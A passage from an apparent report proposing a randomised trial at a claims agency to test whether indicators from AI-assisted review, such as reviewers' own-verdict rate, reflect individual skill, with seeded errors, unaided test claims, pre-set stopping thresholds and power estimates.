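3. **Randomisation.** A third of the teams work without AI, a third get the AI, and a third get the AI and a bonus for a high own-verdict rate. The agency assigns whole teams because colleagues compare notes.
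4. **Seeded errors.** For six months, 2 per cent of the claims in the AI teams are closed claims with a wrong recommendation and another 2 per cent are closed claims with a correct one. Each reviewer meets about 104 of each. The same cases can serve as anchor cases when the AI changes.
5. **Tool change.** After three months, half of the teams in each AI group switch to a new version and the others keep the old one. An agency that also wanted to know how people cope with a failing AI could add a version of Liu's stress test using closed claims.
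6. **Criterion.** At the end of the six months, every reviewer decides 60 new claims without AI. Specialists who have not used the AI settle the answers beforehand.
7. **Follow-up.** The AI stays off for four weeks, and everyone then decides another 60 new claims.

The agency should commit to these thresholds before the trial starts:

- It stops using an indicator as a sign of individual capability if the 95 per cent interval for its correlation with unaided scores lies entirely below 0.3. It calculates this among the reviewers with AI and no bonus, separately for each version of the AI, and then pools the results.
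- It also stops if the indicator correlates at least as strongly with reading speed as with unaided scores.
- It makes no comparisons across versions if the new version shifts the average value by more than half a standard deviation. It assigned the versions at random, so a shift that large is unlikely to reflect skill.
- It ends the bonus if the unaided scores of the rewarded reviewers are clearly lower than those of reviewers with AI and no bonus.

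With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.5, which is a modest requirement for an indicator that could affect someone's job. The 120 reviewers in the relevant group provide about as much information as 100 unrelated people if teammates resemble each other slightly. The rule would then reject about 86 per cent of useless indicators and less than 1 per cent of indicators with a true correlation of 0.6.

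Failing to reject an indicator doesn't show that it is valid. If the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.50, the agency doesn't yet know whether the indicator is good enough, and shouldn't use it to judge staff until a further study puts the whole interval above 0.3.

The trial is less informative about the bonus. With a typical spread of scores, it could measure the difference between rewarded and unrewarded reviewers to within about 2 points. It would probably detect a fall of 3 points, as in the example of the hasty guesses. But if the bonus raised the own-verdict rate by half a standard deviation, scores would rise by less than 2 points, even if an observed correlation of 0.35 between the two were entirely causal. The trial could not distinguish a rise that small from no effect.

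The follow-up could harm claimants if the AI had been preventing errors. During those four weeks, the agency could run the AI without showing reviewers its output and have a colleague recheck every claim on which the AI and the reviewer disagree. If reviewers alone are right about 80 per cent of claims and the AI about 90 per cent, they would disagree on roughly a quarter of claims. Together with the tests and the planted claims, these rechecks would take about 8 per cent of the reviewers' working time over the seven months.
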